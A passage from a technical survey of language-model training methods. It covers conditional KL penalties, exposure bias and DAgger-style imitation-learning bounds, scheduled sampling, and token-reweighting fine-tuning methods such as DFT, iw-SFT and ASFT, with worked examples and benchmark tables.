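where $\pi_\theta^+$ and $\pi_\theta^-$ are the model's distributions over correct and incorrect responses, and $h(p)$ is the entropy of the verdict, at most 0.69 nats. Suppose the correct responses have an entropy of 20 nats and the incorrect ones 60. Raising the pass rate from 30 to 70 per cent then lowers the total by 16 nats, even if the variety within each group does not change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

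An ordinary KL penalty penalizes every change from the reference model, including a higher pass rate. Huang and colleagues' *conditional KL* penalizes drift in the success-conditioned distribution, so the pass rate can rise freely. For each correct rollout, the trainer computes the log-ratio of its probability under the current model to that under the reference model, then subtracts the average log-ratio over the correct rollouts for that prompt. If three correct rollouts have log-ratios of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, their penalties are proportional to 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. If all correct responses become twice as likely, the log-ratios are equal and the penalty is zero. Incorrect rollouts receive no penalty.

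For a group of $G$ rollouts with $n \ge 1$ correct, the average of this estimate is $(n-1)/G$ times the true gradient of the conditional KL. It points in the right direction, but the penalty is weak for prompts with few correct rollouts and zero for those with only one. Conditional KL kept its accuracy advantage over an ordinary KL penalty for up to 20 passes over the MATH dataset. The model with no penalty did better on problems similar to its training data, but its coverage collapsed on the harder Apex 2025 set.

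### Bits per rollout and bits per token

A common argument for distillation is that a reward supplies a fixed number of bits per rollout, while a teacher supplies bits for every token. Zhang also credits distillation with higher information density. For a binary reward, the first half of the argument is correct as an upper limit, because one verdict carries at most one bit regardless of the response's length. It carries a full bit only when the pass rate is 50 per cent, falling to 0.72 bits at 20 per cent and 0.02 bits at 0.2 per cent. A graded reward, such as a measured speedup, can carry more, but the amount need not grow with length.

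The number of bits a teacher supplies per token varies. One measure is the forward KL, the average number of extra bits the student needs to encode a token that the teacher writes. It is 1.32 bits in the three-answer example and falls to zero as the student learns to match the teacher. The concentration of updates that Shao and colleagues measured suggests that many tokens in a response may add almost nothing. The bits describe the teacher's preferences rather than the reward, so a teacher that confidently prefers A would supply many bits but lower the pass rate.

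Variance explains the practical difference between REINFORCE and distillation better than a count of bits does. Suppose a response contains 1,000 tokens that do not affect the reward and one token that decides it. The reward is 1 if that token is B, which has probability 0.2, and 0 otherwise. Each token has one logit with its own parameter and a score variance of 0.16. With a baseline of 0.2, REINFORCE gives each irrelevant logit an average update of zero with variance $0.16 \times 0.16 = 0.0256$. The total variance from these logits is 25.6, while the squared average update of the decisive logit is 0.0256. Averaging over about 1,000 rollouts makes the two equal, and the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant tokens. If a teacher agrees with the student on the irrelevant tokens, their log-ratios are zero and they add no noise to the token-level distillation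 estimate. But where the two disagree about wording that does not affect the answer, distillation also updates the wording.

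## Theory of training on contexts the model does not produce

The calculations of bias and variance took the contexts as given. But a model trained on contexts from a dataset or a teacher produces different ones when it generates text on its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Robotics researchers had met the same problem earlier. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. The program failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings did not fix this. Overfitting was not the cause, since its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. A small steering error took the car toward the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven, and the program steered even worse there.

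### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length. Suppose the teacher $p$ is deterministic, each of $T$ tokens has a cost between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens in contexts that the teacher wrote. Now let the student write. Until its first disagreement, its text is identical to the teacher's, so the chance of any disagreement in $T$ tokens is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the training error no longer constrains the student, which may incur the full cost on each of up to $T$ tokens. If $C$ is the expected total cost, then

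$$C(\pi_\theta) - C(p) \;\le\; T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes really does grow this way. A task with the same arithmetic is to read a list of coin tosses and write, after each toss, whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. Suppose the student works out each entry from its previous entry and the new toss, and makes a slip with probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$. One slip makes every later entry wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of wrong entries is

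$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac12 - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}.$$

| Entries | Expected mistakes, teacher's contexts | Expected mistakes, student's contexts | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 entries multiplies the mistakes by 10 in the teacher's contexts and by 60 in the student's.

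### Labels in the learner's own contexts

A teacher could instead look at the student's list, mistakes included, recount the tosses and supply the correct next entry. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, does this repeatedly. The first student trains on the teacher's own sequences. In each later round, the current student chooses every action, the teacher records what it would have done in each context the student reached, and a new student trains on all the data collected so far.

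To bound the cost, Ross and colleagues imagine that the student writes the first $t$ tokens and the teacher finishes the response. Call this combination $\pi_{1:t}$. Moving from $\pi_{1:t-1}$ to $\pi_{1:t}$ changes only who writes token $t$. Let $Q^p(c,a)$ be the expected cost of writing token $a$ in context $c$ and leaving the rest to the teacher, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong token can add to that cost. Then

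$$C(\pi_\theta) - C(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[Q^p(c_t, \pi_\theta) - Q^p(c_t, p)\Big] \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the student's rate of disagreement in its own contexts. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to length. In the coin task $u$ is 1, because a teacher who recounts gets the next entry right regardless of the previous one. If nothing can repair a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again $T^2\varepsilon$.

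The two bounds use different error rates, and the second rate may be harder to keep low. The student only has to update the last entry to copy the teacher in contexts the teacher produced, but it has to recount the whole list to recover from a mistake. If it gets 5 per cent of recounts wrong, it makes 5 mistakes in 100 entries, slightly more than the 4.7 it made without the extra training. In 1,000 entries, it makes 50 mistakes instead of 284.

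DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one student in the sequence has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single student on all the contexts collected. If no student can do well on those contexts, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Bagnell reports that the method often works well anyway, and that in the driving game it soon brought failures close to zero with the same number of labels from the teacher.

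### When length stops mattering

The quadratic bound holds the error rate per token fixed as responses get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead fix the number of demonstrations, $n$, and ask how well a student performs after training on them with the logarithmic loss, the loss of supervised fine-tuning. For a deterministic teacher, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

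$$J(p) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained student, $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward a response can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate students that training selects from. The bound does not depend on the length $T$. With a million candidates, a reward of at most 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 0.1, whether each demonstration has 100 tokens or 10,000. The standard earlier analysis gave a bound $T$ times as large.

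The proof treats the whole response as one observation. Fine-tuning is maximum likelihood over whole responses, so standard theory bounds the distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over responses. This also bounds the probability that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in a response. That probability is the same whether the contexts come from the teacher or the student, because the two texts are identical up to the first departure. A response that departs loses at most $R_{\max}$.

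In the coin task, a slip rate of 0.001 gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one slip in 100 entries. Keeping that chance the same over 1,000 entries requires a slip rate of 0.0001. Longer demonstrations can make this lower rate possible because they contain more labels for learning the same rule.

That reasoning depends on several assumptions. The same parameters must serve every position, as they do in a transformer; if each position had its own, the bound would regain a factor of $T$. The total reward must not grow with length. This holds when only the final answer is scored, but if every token can earn a reward, $R_{\max}$ equals $T$. The teacher must be deterministic for the shortfall to fall in proportion to $1/n$. Language-model teachers usually sample their tokens, and for them the rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$, though still without a factor of $T$ when the total reward is bounded. One of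 the candidate students must also match the teacher exactly.

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on fine-tuning for every class of students, even if it queries the teacher in the student's contexts. Such queries can still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action is random and very hard to imitate, but any bad first action is easy to correct at the second step. Fine-tuning has to learn the first step, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

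In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a walking simulation and an Atari game, students trained on a fixed number of demonstrations did no worse as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. In a language task, a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, and it failed more often as length increased. They attribute this to the task becoming harder, because the norms of the teacher network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew with length. Long mathematical solutions may resemble the bracket task more than the walking simulation, since problems that need more steps are often harder in other ways too.

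### Weak students and noisy teachers

Distillation into a much smaller model probably violates the assumption that the student can match the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the student's distance from the teacher can then depend on response length again. They compare distributions over whole responses using the squared Hellinger distance, which, like KL, is zero when the two distributions are the same. In their example, the best available student is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the teacher, but next-token training selects one at a distance of order $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the response length, until the distance reaches a constant.

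Training on the student's contexts does not remove this problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums per-token losses, including those of online imitation methods such as DAgger, has the same worst-case dependence on length. A different estimator avoids this dependence in principle, but requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models.

The theoretical case for training on the student's own contexts is stronger when the teacher is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting in which each of an ideal teacher's choices is replaced at random with probability $\eta$, and the student must match the ideal teacher. Foster and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that fine-tuning approaches the teacher that wrote the data, which here is the noisy one. The number of fixed demonstrations needed to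 approach the ideal teacher can grow exponentially with length $T$, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With 1 per cent noise, only about one demonstration in 23,000 reaches 1,000 tokens without a corrupted token, and the text after a corrupted token may contain no information about the ideal path.

When the student writes the contexts, a corrupted label does not enter the text, so the student can stay on a good path while the teacher's labels, most of them correct, accumulate along it. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, when the noise is known, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the length. Unlike in standard on-policy distillation, the student in their method writes as it will after deployment, for example by always choosing its most likely token, and the loss compares the noisy teacher with a student to which the same noise has been added. In small tests on modular addition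 and school mathematics, the method outperformed fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation when the teacher was noisy, and was competitive with both when it was not.

### Can a language model recover?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, question whether the argument from recovery applies to language models. A car can steer back to the middle of the road, but a language model can only append tokens, so unless it can backtrack, they argue, the usual reason for training on the learner's own contexts does not obviously apply. In the notation above, if one wrong token ruins the response, $u$ is as large as the whole cost of failure, and the DAgger bound is no better than the one for the teacher's contexts.

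The objection is strongest when a model answers directly, or when every token counts toward the result. A model that reasons before answering can correct a mistake that remains in its context. After writing "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21", it can add that multiplication comes first and give the correct answer, 11. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not penalize the earlier mistake.

The results in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that such recovery is often possible. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 22.5 per cent of the problems on eight mathematics benchmarks. When it wrote only the first part of each solution and a four-billion-parameter teacher finished it, 53.7 per cent of the answers were correct, averaged over cuts at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the student's text. This is the combination $\pi_{1:t}$ from the DAgger proof. Some of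 the partial solutions contained no mistake yet, so the difference overstates how often the teacher repaired one. Still, a correct answer was reachable from the student's text more than half of the time. Whether a student can learn to make the same repairs depends on its own abilities.

### Labels that no longer fit

Training on the model's own contexts requires labels that suit those contexts, which a fixed dataset does not provide. Scheduled sampling (Bengio et al., 2015) still uses the dataset's token at each position as the label, but it changes the context. The trainer keeps each dataset token in the context with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise replaces it with a token sampled from the model. During training, $\lambda$ falls from 1 toward 0, so the contexts increasingly come from the model.

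Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this procedure can favour the wrong model even with unlimited data. For sequences of two symbols, with data distribution $P$ and model $Q$, its objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_1}\|Q_{x_1}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2|z}\|Q_{x_2|z}) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2}\|Q_{x_2|z}).$$

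The last term compares the model's prediction after $z$ with $P_{x_2}$, the overall frequency of second symbols. When the model has replaced the first symbol, the label still depends on the original symbol, which is no longer in the context.

Suppose half the data reads "New York" and half "Los Angeles". If the training example is "New York" and the model samples "Los", training raises the probability of "York" after "Los". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best model under this objective follows "Los" with "Angeles" 75 per cent of the time, and a quarter of its outputs are "Los York" or "New Angeles". With $\lambda = 0$, the second word does not depend on the first, and half the outputs are wrong. Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár speculates that training stopped before it reached this optimum.

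In the common formula, scheduled sampling changes the context $c$ but keeps a label written for another context. DAgger and on-policy distillation avoid this mismatch by getting a new label or judgement from the teacher. Reinforcement learning also avoids it, because the label is the token the model itself sampled in that context.

### Teachers in unfamiliar contexts

A new label or judgement is useful only if the teacher is reliable in the student's contexts. Zhang notes that covering these contexts requires the teacher to evaluate text that may contain the student's mistakes, unfamiliar reasoning or unusual tokenization. Ma and colleagues tested how much starting from the student's text affects a teacher's problem solving. They had three versions of the same four-billion-parameter model solve problems from scratch and continue from the same partial solutions by the student. The first was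 the original model, the second had further reinforcement learning on complete problems, and the third had reinforcement learning on continuing the student's partial solutions, with a reward for a correct final answer. The teacher could not edit the student's text, so it had to correct any of the student's mistakes in its continuation.

| Teacher | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy from student's text | Student after on-policy distillation |
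|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Trained on complete problems | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 |
| Trained on student's partial solutions | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems from scratch but only 0.5 points better at continuing the student's work, and it did not produce a better student. The teacher trained on partial solutions was slightly worse at solving problems from scratch but produced the best student. The differences between students are small, so the teachers' scores are clearer evidence.

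The teacher trained on complete problems fell furthest behind the third teacher on long partial solutions. The gap was 1.4 and 0.9 points when the student had written 20 and 40 per cent of a solution, and 4.3 and 3.6 points at 60 and 80 per cent. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier finding, from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, that a teacher's advantage in continuing the student's text can shrink as that text gets longer.

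If a teacher judges tokens poorly late in long rollouts, one response is to train only on the early part of each rollout. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a student trained on rollouts cut at 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384 reached 44.5 per cent, compared with 39.4 for standard on-policy distillation from the same teacher. This is consistent with poor judgements late in long rollouts, but it doesn't show that they caused the difference. Distillation uses the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, and the teacher's accuracy in finishing a solution is only an indirect measure of this. A teacher may judge the next token sensibly in a solution that it would fail to complete. It may also give high probability to a token that repeats the student's mistake and still complete the solution correctly.

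## Experiments that change only the weights on fixed data

One can keep a dataset's contexts and labels fixed and change only how much each token or response counts, which takes less compute than training on the model's own contexts. Much of the work on this approach starts from the argument that ordinary fine-tuning is already a policy gradient, but with an unsuitable reward.

### The implied reward of fine-tuning

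For a prompt with one written response $y^\star$, the fine-tuning gradient is the score of $y^\star$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply and divide it by the model's probability, which turns it into an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

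This is REINFORCE with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else. A demonstration with probability 0.5 has an implied reward of 2, and one with probability 0.002 has 500. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards make training unstable and cause overfitting to unlikely demonstrations. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the weight by $\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$ under a stop-gradient, so that every demonstration has an implied reward of 1. In the A/B/C example, this turns the fine-tuning step on B into the expected policy-gradient step.

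The algebra is exact, but the claim about instability does not follow from it. A reward of 500 would cause very noisy updates if training depended on the model sampling a response with probability 0.002. Fine-tuning takes the response from the dataset, so the large reward and the small sampling probability cancel before any update, and the change to a label's logit never exceeds 1.

DFT is better understood as changing the objective. Because $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, it maximises the probability of the label, whereas standard supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability. For long responses the product of token probabilities is too small to use as a weight, so Wu and colleagues weight each token by its own probability. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 then get those values as their weights, instead of each getting the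 product, 0.36. This token-level version maximises the expected number of tokens on which the model matches the demonstration when it samples each token given the prompt and the demonstration's preceding tokens.

### Unlikely labels and competing labels

DFT updates the logit of a label with probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ in fine-tuning, so it barely changes the logit of an unlikely label. If only the label's logit can move, in small steps and at the same learning rate, DFT takes about three times as long as fine-tuning to raise the label's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and about 70 times as long to raise it from 0.002 to 0.5.

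The two objectives also have different optima when the data contain several labels for one context. Suppose a context is followed by C in 60 per cent of its examples and by B in 40 per cent. Fine-tuning converges to those proportions. DFT maximises $0.6\,\pi_\theta(C) + 0.4\,\pi_\theta(B)$, which is largest when C has probability 1. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, in general, DFT eventually puts all probability on the most common label.

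DFT may initially favour a less common label. Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and B is a less common label than C. DFT raises the logit of B by 0.052 and that of C by 0.046, because the model already prefers B to C. Supervised fine-tuning raises them by 0.2 and 0.5. *PriFT* (2026) shows this feedback in a trained model. DFT quickly pushed many likely tokens toward probability one, while many unlikely tokens stayed near zero. Wu and colleagues saw the same polarisation over their training set, where the least likely tokens were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". Wu and colleagues suggest that a model need not fit these tokens closely.

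### The bound behind importance weighting

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive a different weight. They suppose that a source $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the responses and a filter kept those with a reward of 1. Using importance ratios, they write the model's expected reward as an average over the source's responses, with ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$,

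$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R\,u\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R\,(1 + \log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so maximising the right-hand side is fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The derivation requires that rewards are never negative and that the source can produce every response the model can. The bound is tight when the ratio $u$ is 1 for every accepted response, such as at the start of training if the model generated the data. It loosens as the model moves away from the source, because it replaces a ratio of 2 with 1.69 and a ratio of 10 with 3.30.

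To keep the bound tight, Qin and Springenberg introduce a third distribution $q$ and apply the same inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,R\,\Big(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}\Big)\right].$$

With $q$ fixed, maximizing the bound is fine-tuning with weight $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on each accepted response. The bound is tight when $q$ equals the current model, but the gradient is then the importance-sampled policy gradient, which has high variance. Importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT) therefore uses a slightly older copy of the model as $q$ and clips or smooths the ratio.

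Qin and Springenberg illustrate the difference with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right lever always gives 1. If the source pulls each equally often, two-thirds of the successes come from the right lever. A model fine-tuned on the successes therefore pulls right two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With importance weights, repeated rounds of exact fitting would raise the share of right pulls from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and eventually 1. Always pulling right is the best policy here, but Qin and Springenberg note that unbounded weights can discard too much useful data.

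DFT would also learn to pull only the right lever here, but it does not divide by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which matters when the source pulls one lever more often than the other. Suppose the source pulls left four times in five. Out of 100 pulls, 40 successes come from the left and 20 from the right. Fine-tuning then gives an average reward of 2/3. Importance weighting corrects for the uneven pulls and still reaches 1. DFT converges to the most common label, so it always pulls left and averages 1/2, less than the source's 0.6.

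### Results for the two methods

Qin and Springenberg tested iw-SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on S1.1K, a set of 1,000 curated reasoning traces. They attribute the traces to Google's Gemini Flash, whose parameters they could not access, so they used the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The importance weights are therefore larger for responses whose probability has risen since training began, and do not correct for the distribution the responses actually came from. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, iw-SFT reached 66.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, iw-SFT reached 64.1 per cent, compared with 60.6. On MATH500 the difference was 0.4 points.

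Wu and colleagues tested both methods on a larger scale. They fine-tuned five models for one pass over 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset, then averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
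| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on every model. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it did better at all four learning rates tested, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the gap. The optimiser, AdamW, divides gradients by a running estimate of their size, which largely cancels any uniform rescaling. The gains must therefore come mainly from the relative weights of different tokens.

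Ordinary fine-tuning was also a weak baseline on this dataset, lowering the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 6.7 to 2.5 per cent. After three passes over higher-quality solutions from OpenR1-Math, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 38.2 per cent with DFT. The fine-tuning score was nearly as high as DFT's score with the original data.

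### Drift and anchoring

In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that DFT could make a model worse outside mathematics. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, DFT moved the model much further from its starting distribution than fine-tuning did, and lowered its average score below the starting level. They attribute this to the feedback described above, which concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data.

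They also offer a proof that DFT optimises a tighter bound on expected reward than fine-tuning whenever the demonstrations have unequal probabilities. The proof compares only the terms containing $\log \pi_\theta$ and drops constants that differ between the two bounds. Suppose the source and the model both give two correct responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Then the expected reward and fine-tuning's full bound are both 1, while DFT's full bound is looser, at 0.92.

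Their method, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), adds a penalty on the forward KL from the frozen starting model to the current one. The starting model acts as a teacher in the dataset's contexts, so ASFT changes labels as well as weights. The medical results below are for LLaMA-2-7B and the mathematics results for Qwen2.5-7B. The averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because some printed in the paper are off by up to 0.8 points.

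| Training data | Before | Fine-tuning | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medical, 100,000 examples | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics, 10,000 examples | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| Mathematics, 100,000 examples | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.8 | 30.5 |

The anchor helped most where DFT had failed. It did not help ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 31.0 on the smaller medical set with a KL penalty and 33.4 without one. With ten times as much medical data, DFT overtook fine-tuning even without an anchor. On code, LLaMA-2-7B scored 27.0 with ASFT, 26.4 with fine-tuning and 19.8 with DFT.

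Some of these comparisons are noisy. DFT scores 26.0 instead of 29.2 on the smaller medical set in a second table in the same paper. Fine-tuning cut the score of a 72-billion-parameter model from 72.9 to 33.8 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 11.6 points, so the drop looks more like a failed run than an effect of the weights. The anchor also requires holding a second model in memory, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes in full fine-tuning.

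*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant for a 744-billion-parameter model that evaluates the penalty only on the dataset's tokens, so it changes only the weights. Differentiating its loss gives a demonstrated token the weight $p + 0.1\,(p_0/p - 1)$, where $p_0$ is its probability under the starting model. For a token that starts at 0.2, the weight is 0.44 instead of DFT's 0.5 if its probability rises to 0.5, and 0.2 instead of 0.1 if its probability falls to 0.1.

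### Strong and weak starting models

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) places fine-tuning and DFT in one family of losses, $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$. The weight of a label is $p^\alpha$ and the update to its logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning, and $\alpha = 1$ gives DFT. *InfoSFT* (2026) divides a label's weight by its probability to get an effective reward, which for this family is $p^{\alpha-1}$.

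| Probability of the label | Update, $\alpha \to 0$ | Update, $\alpha = 1$ | Update, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | Nearly 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | Nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

Li and colleagues compared training on log-probability with training on probability, using tasks that pretraining had covered to different degrees. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a training token was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles built from ornamental letter fonts. On mathematics, switching from log-probability to probability raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 17.0 to 32.8 per cent. On medical reasoning, the two losses differed by less than two points for each of the four models. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and none after training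 on probability, which also made its answers less similar to the correct ones than before training.

The strength of the starting model had a similar effect within a single task. For Qwen2.5 models trained on general instruction data, the log-probability objective performed better at three billion parameters and the probability objective performed better at 14 billion.

One of their experiments tests the implied-reward explanation. They kept the ordinary loss, with its weight of 1, but skipped every token whose probability was below 0.2. The remaining tokens still had an implied reward of $1/p$, yet the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.0 per cent, almost the same as with DFT's loss. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.2 per cent with the cut-off and 36.5 per cent with DFT's loss. When they trained the smaller model on only the most likely tenth of tokens, it achieved its best results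 with all three losses tested. Most of the benefit on mathematics therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, and making the implied reward uniform is only one way to do that.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this interpretation with controlled experiments on synthetic tasks. DFT outperformed fine-tuning when the examples were too hard for the size of the dataset, but it had limited ability to fit highly complex data.

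### Weights as target distributions

A label can have a low probability because it is noisy, because it is one of many acceptable choices, or because it contains knowledge the model still needs to learn. DFT gives the label a low weight in all three cases. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* adds that a non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken the update toward a demonstrated token but can't reverse it.

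*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* makes explicit what happens to the rest of the supervision. Since cross-entropy moves the logits by the target minus the model's distribution, any token-level loss has an implied target, which is the model's current distribution plus the update. For a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, this is

$$Q = w\,\delta_{y} + (1-w)\,\pi_\theta,$$

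where $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the demonstrated token and a stop-gradient holds $\pi_\theta$ fixed. Fine-tuning on B has the target 0, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, while DFT has the target 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08. The part of the target that copies the model has no effect on the update. If training reached each target before computing the next, the probability of B would go from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.83, but a label starting at 0.002 would only roughly double each time.

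The paper's method, Target-SFT, keeps $w$ equal to the label's probability but replaces the part of the target copied from the model with a mixture of the model and a teacher. If the mixture is all teacher, and the teacher gives A, B and C its usual probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, their targets are 0.08, 0.84 and 0.08. The logit of B then rises by 0.64, compared with 0.16 under DFT. Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and dataset tested. Because the teacher supplies new labels, this result does not isolate the effect of weighting.

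The paper's baselines isolate the effect of the weights, and their results complicate the division of starting models into strong and weak. Trained on NuminaMath-CoT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.3 per cent with the probability loss and 23.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Trained on 15,000 OpenR1 solutions, the same model scored 32.2 with the probability loss and 40.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. Which loss works better therefore depends on the demonstrations as well as on the model's prior knowledge. On medical reasoning with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the probability loss scored 8.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues had found a gap of 1.3 points with the same model and dataset.

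### The contexts stay off-policy

DFT matches a policy gradient only for the choice of a token in a given context, because its weight does not include the probability of reaching that context. If the model gave each token of a solution a probability of 0.8, it would reproduce the first 99 tokens about once in four billion attempts, but DFT would still give the hundredth token the same weight as the first. Reweighting also cannot add contexts that are missing from the data, such as those that contain the model's own mistakes.

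The model writes its own contexts in all of these benchmarks, so a higher score shows that the weighting helped there, but not how much the model would have gained from training in those contexts. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 140,000 correct responses that it had written before training. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 24.0 per cent and DFT 35.4, compared with 18.0 and 31.6 when the training data were the NuminaMath-CoT solutions. The 11.5-point gap on the model's own responses is an effect of weighting. The gains of 6.0 and 3.9 points from switching datasets are harder to attribute, because the contexts, the labels and the number of examples all changed. In the same experiment GRPO, which sampled new responses throughout training, reached 32.0 per cent, but it also differed from DFT in its weights and learning rate.

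## Experiments that change where the contexts come from

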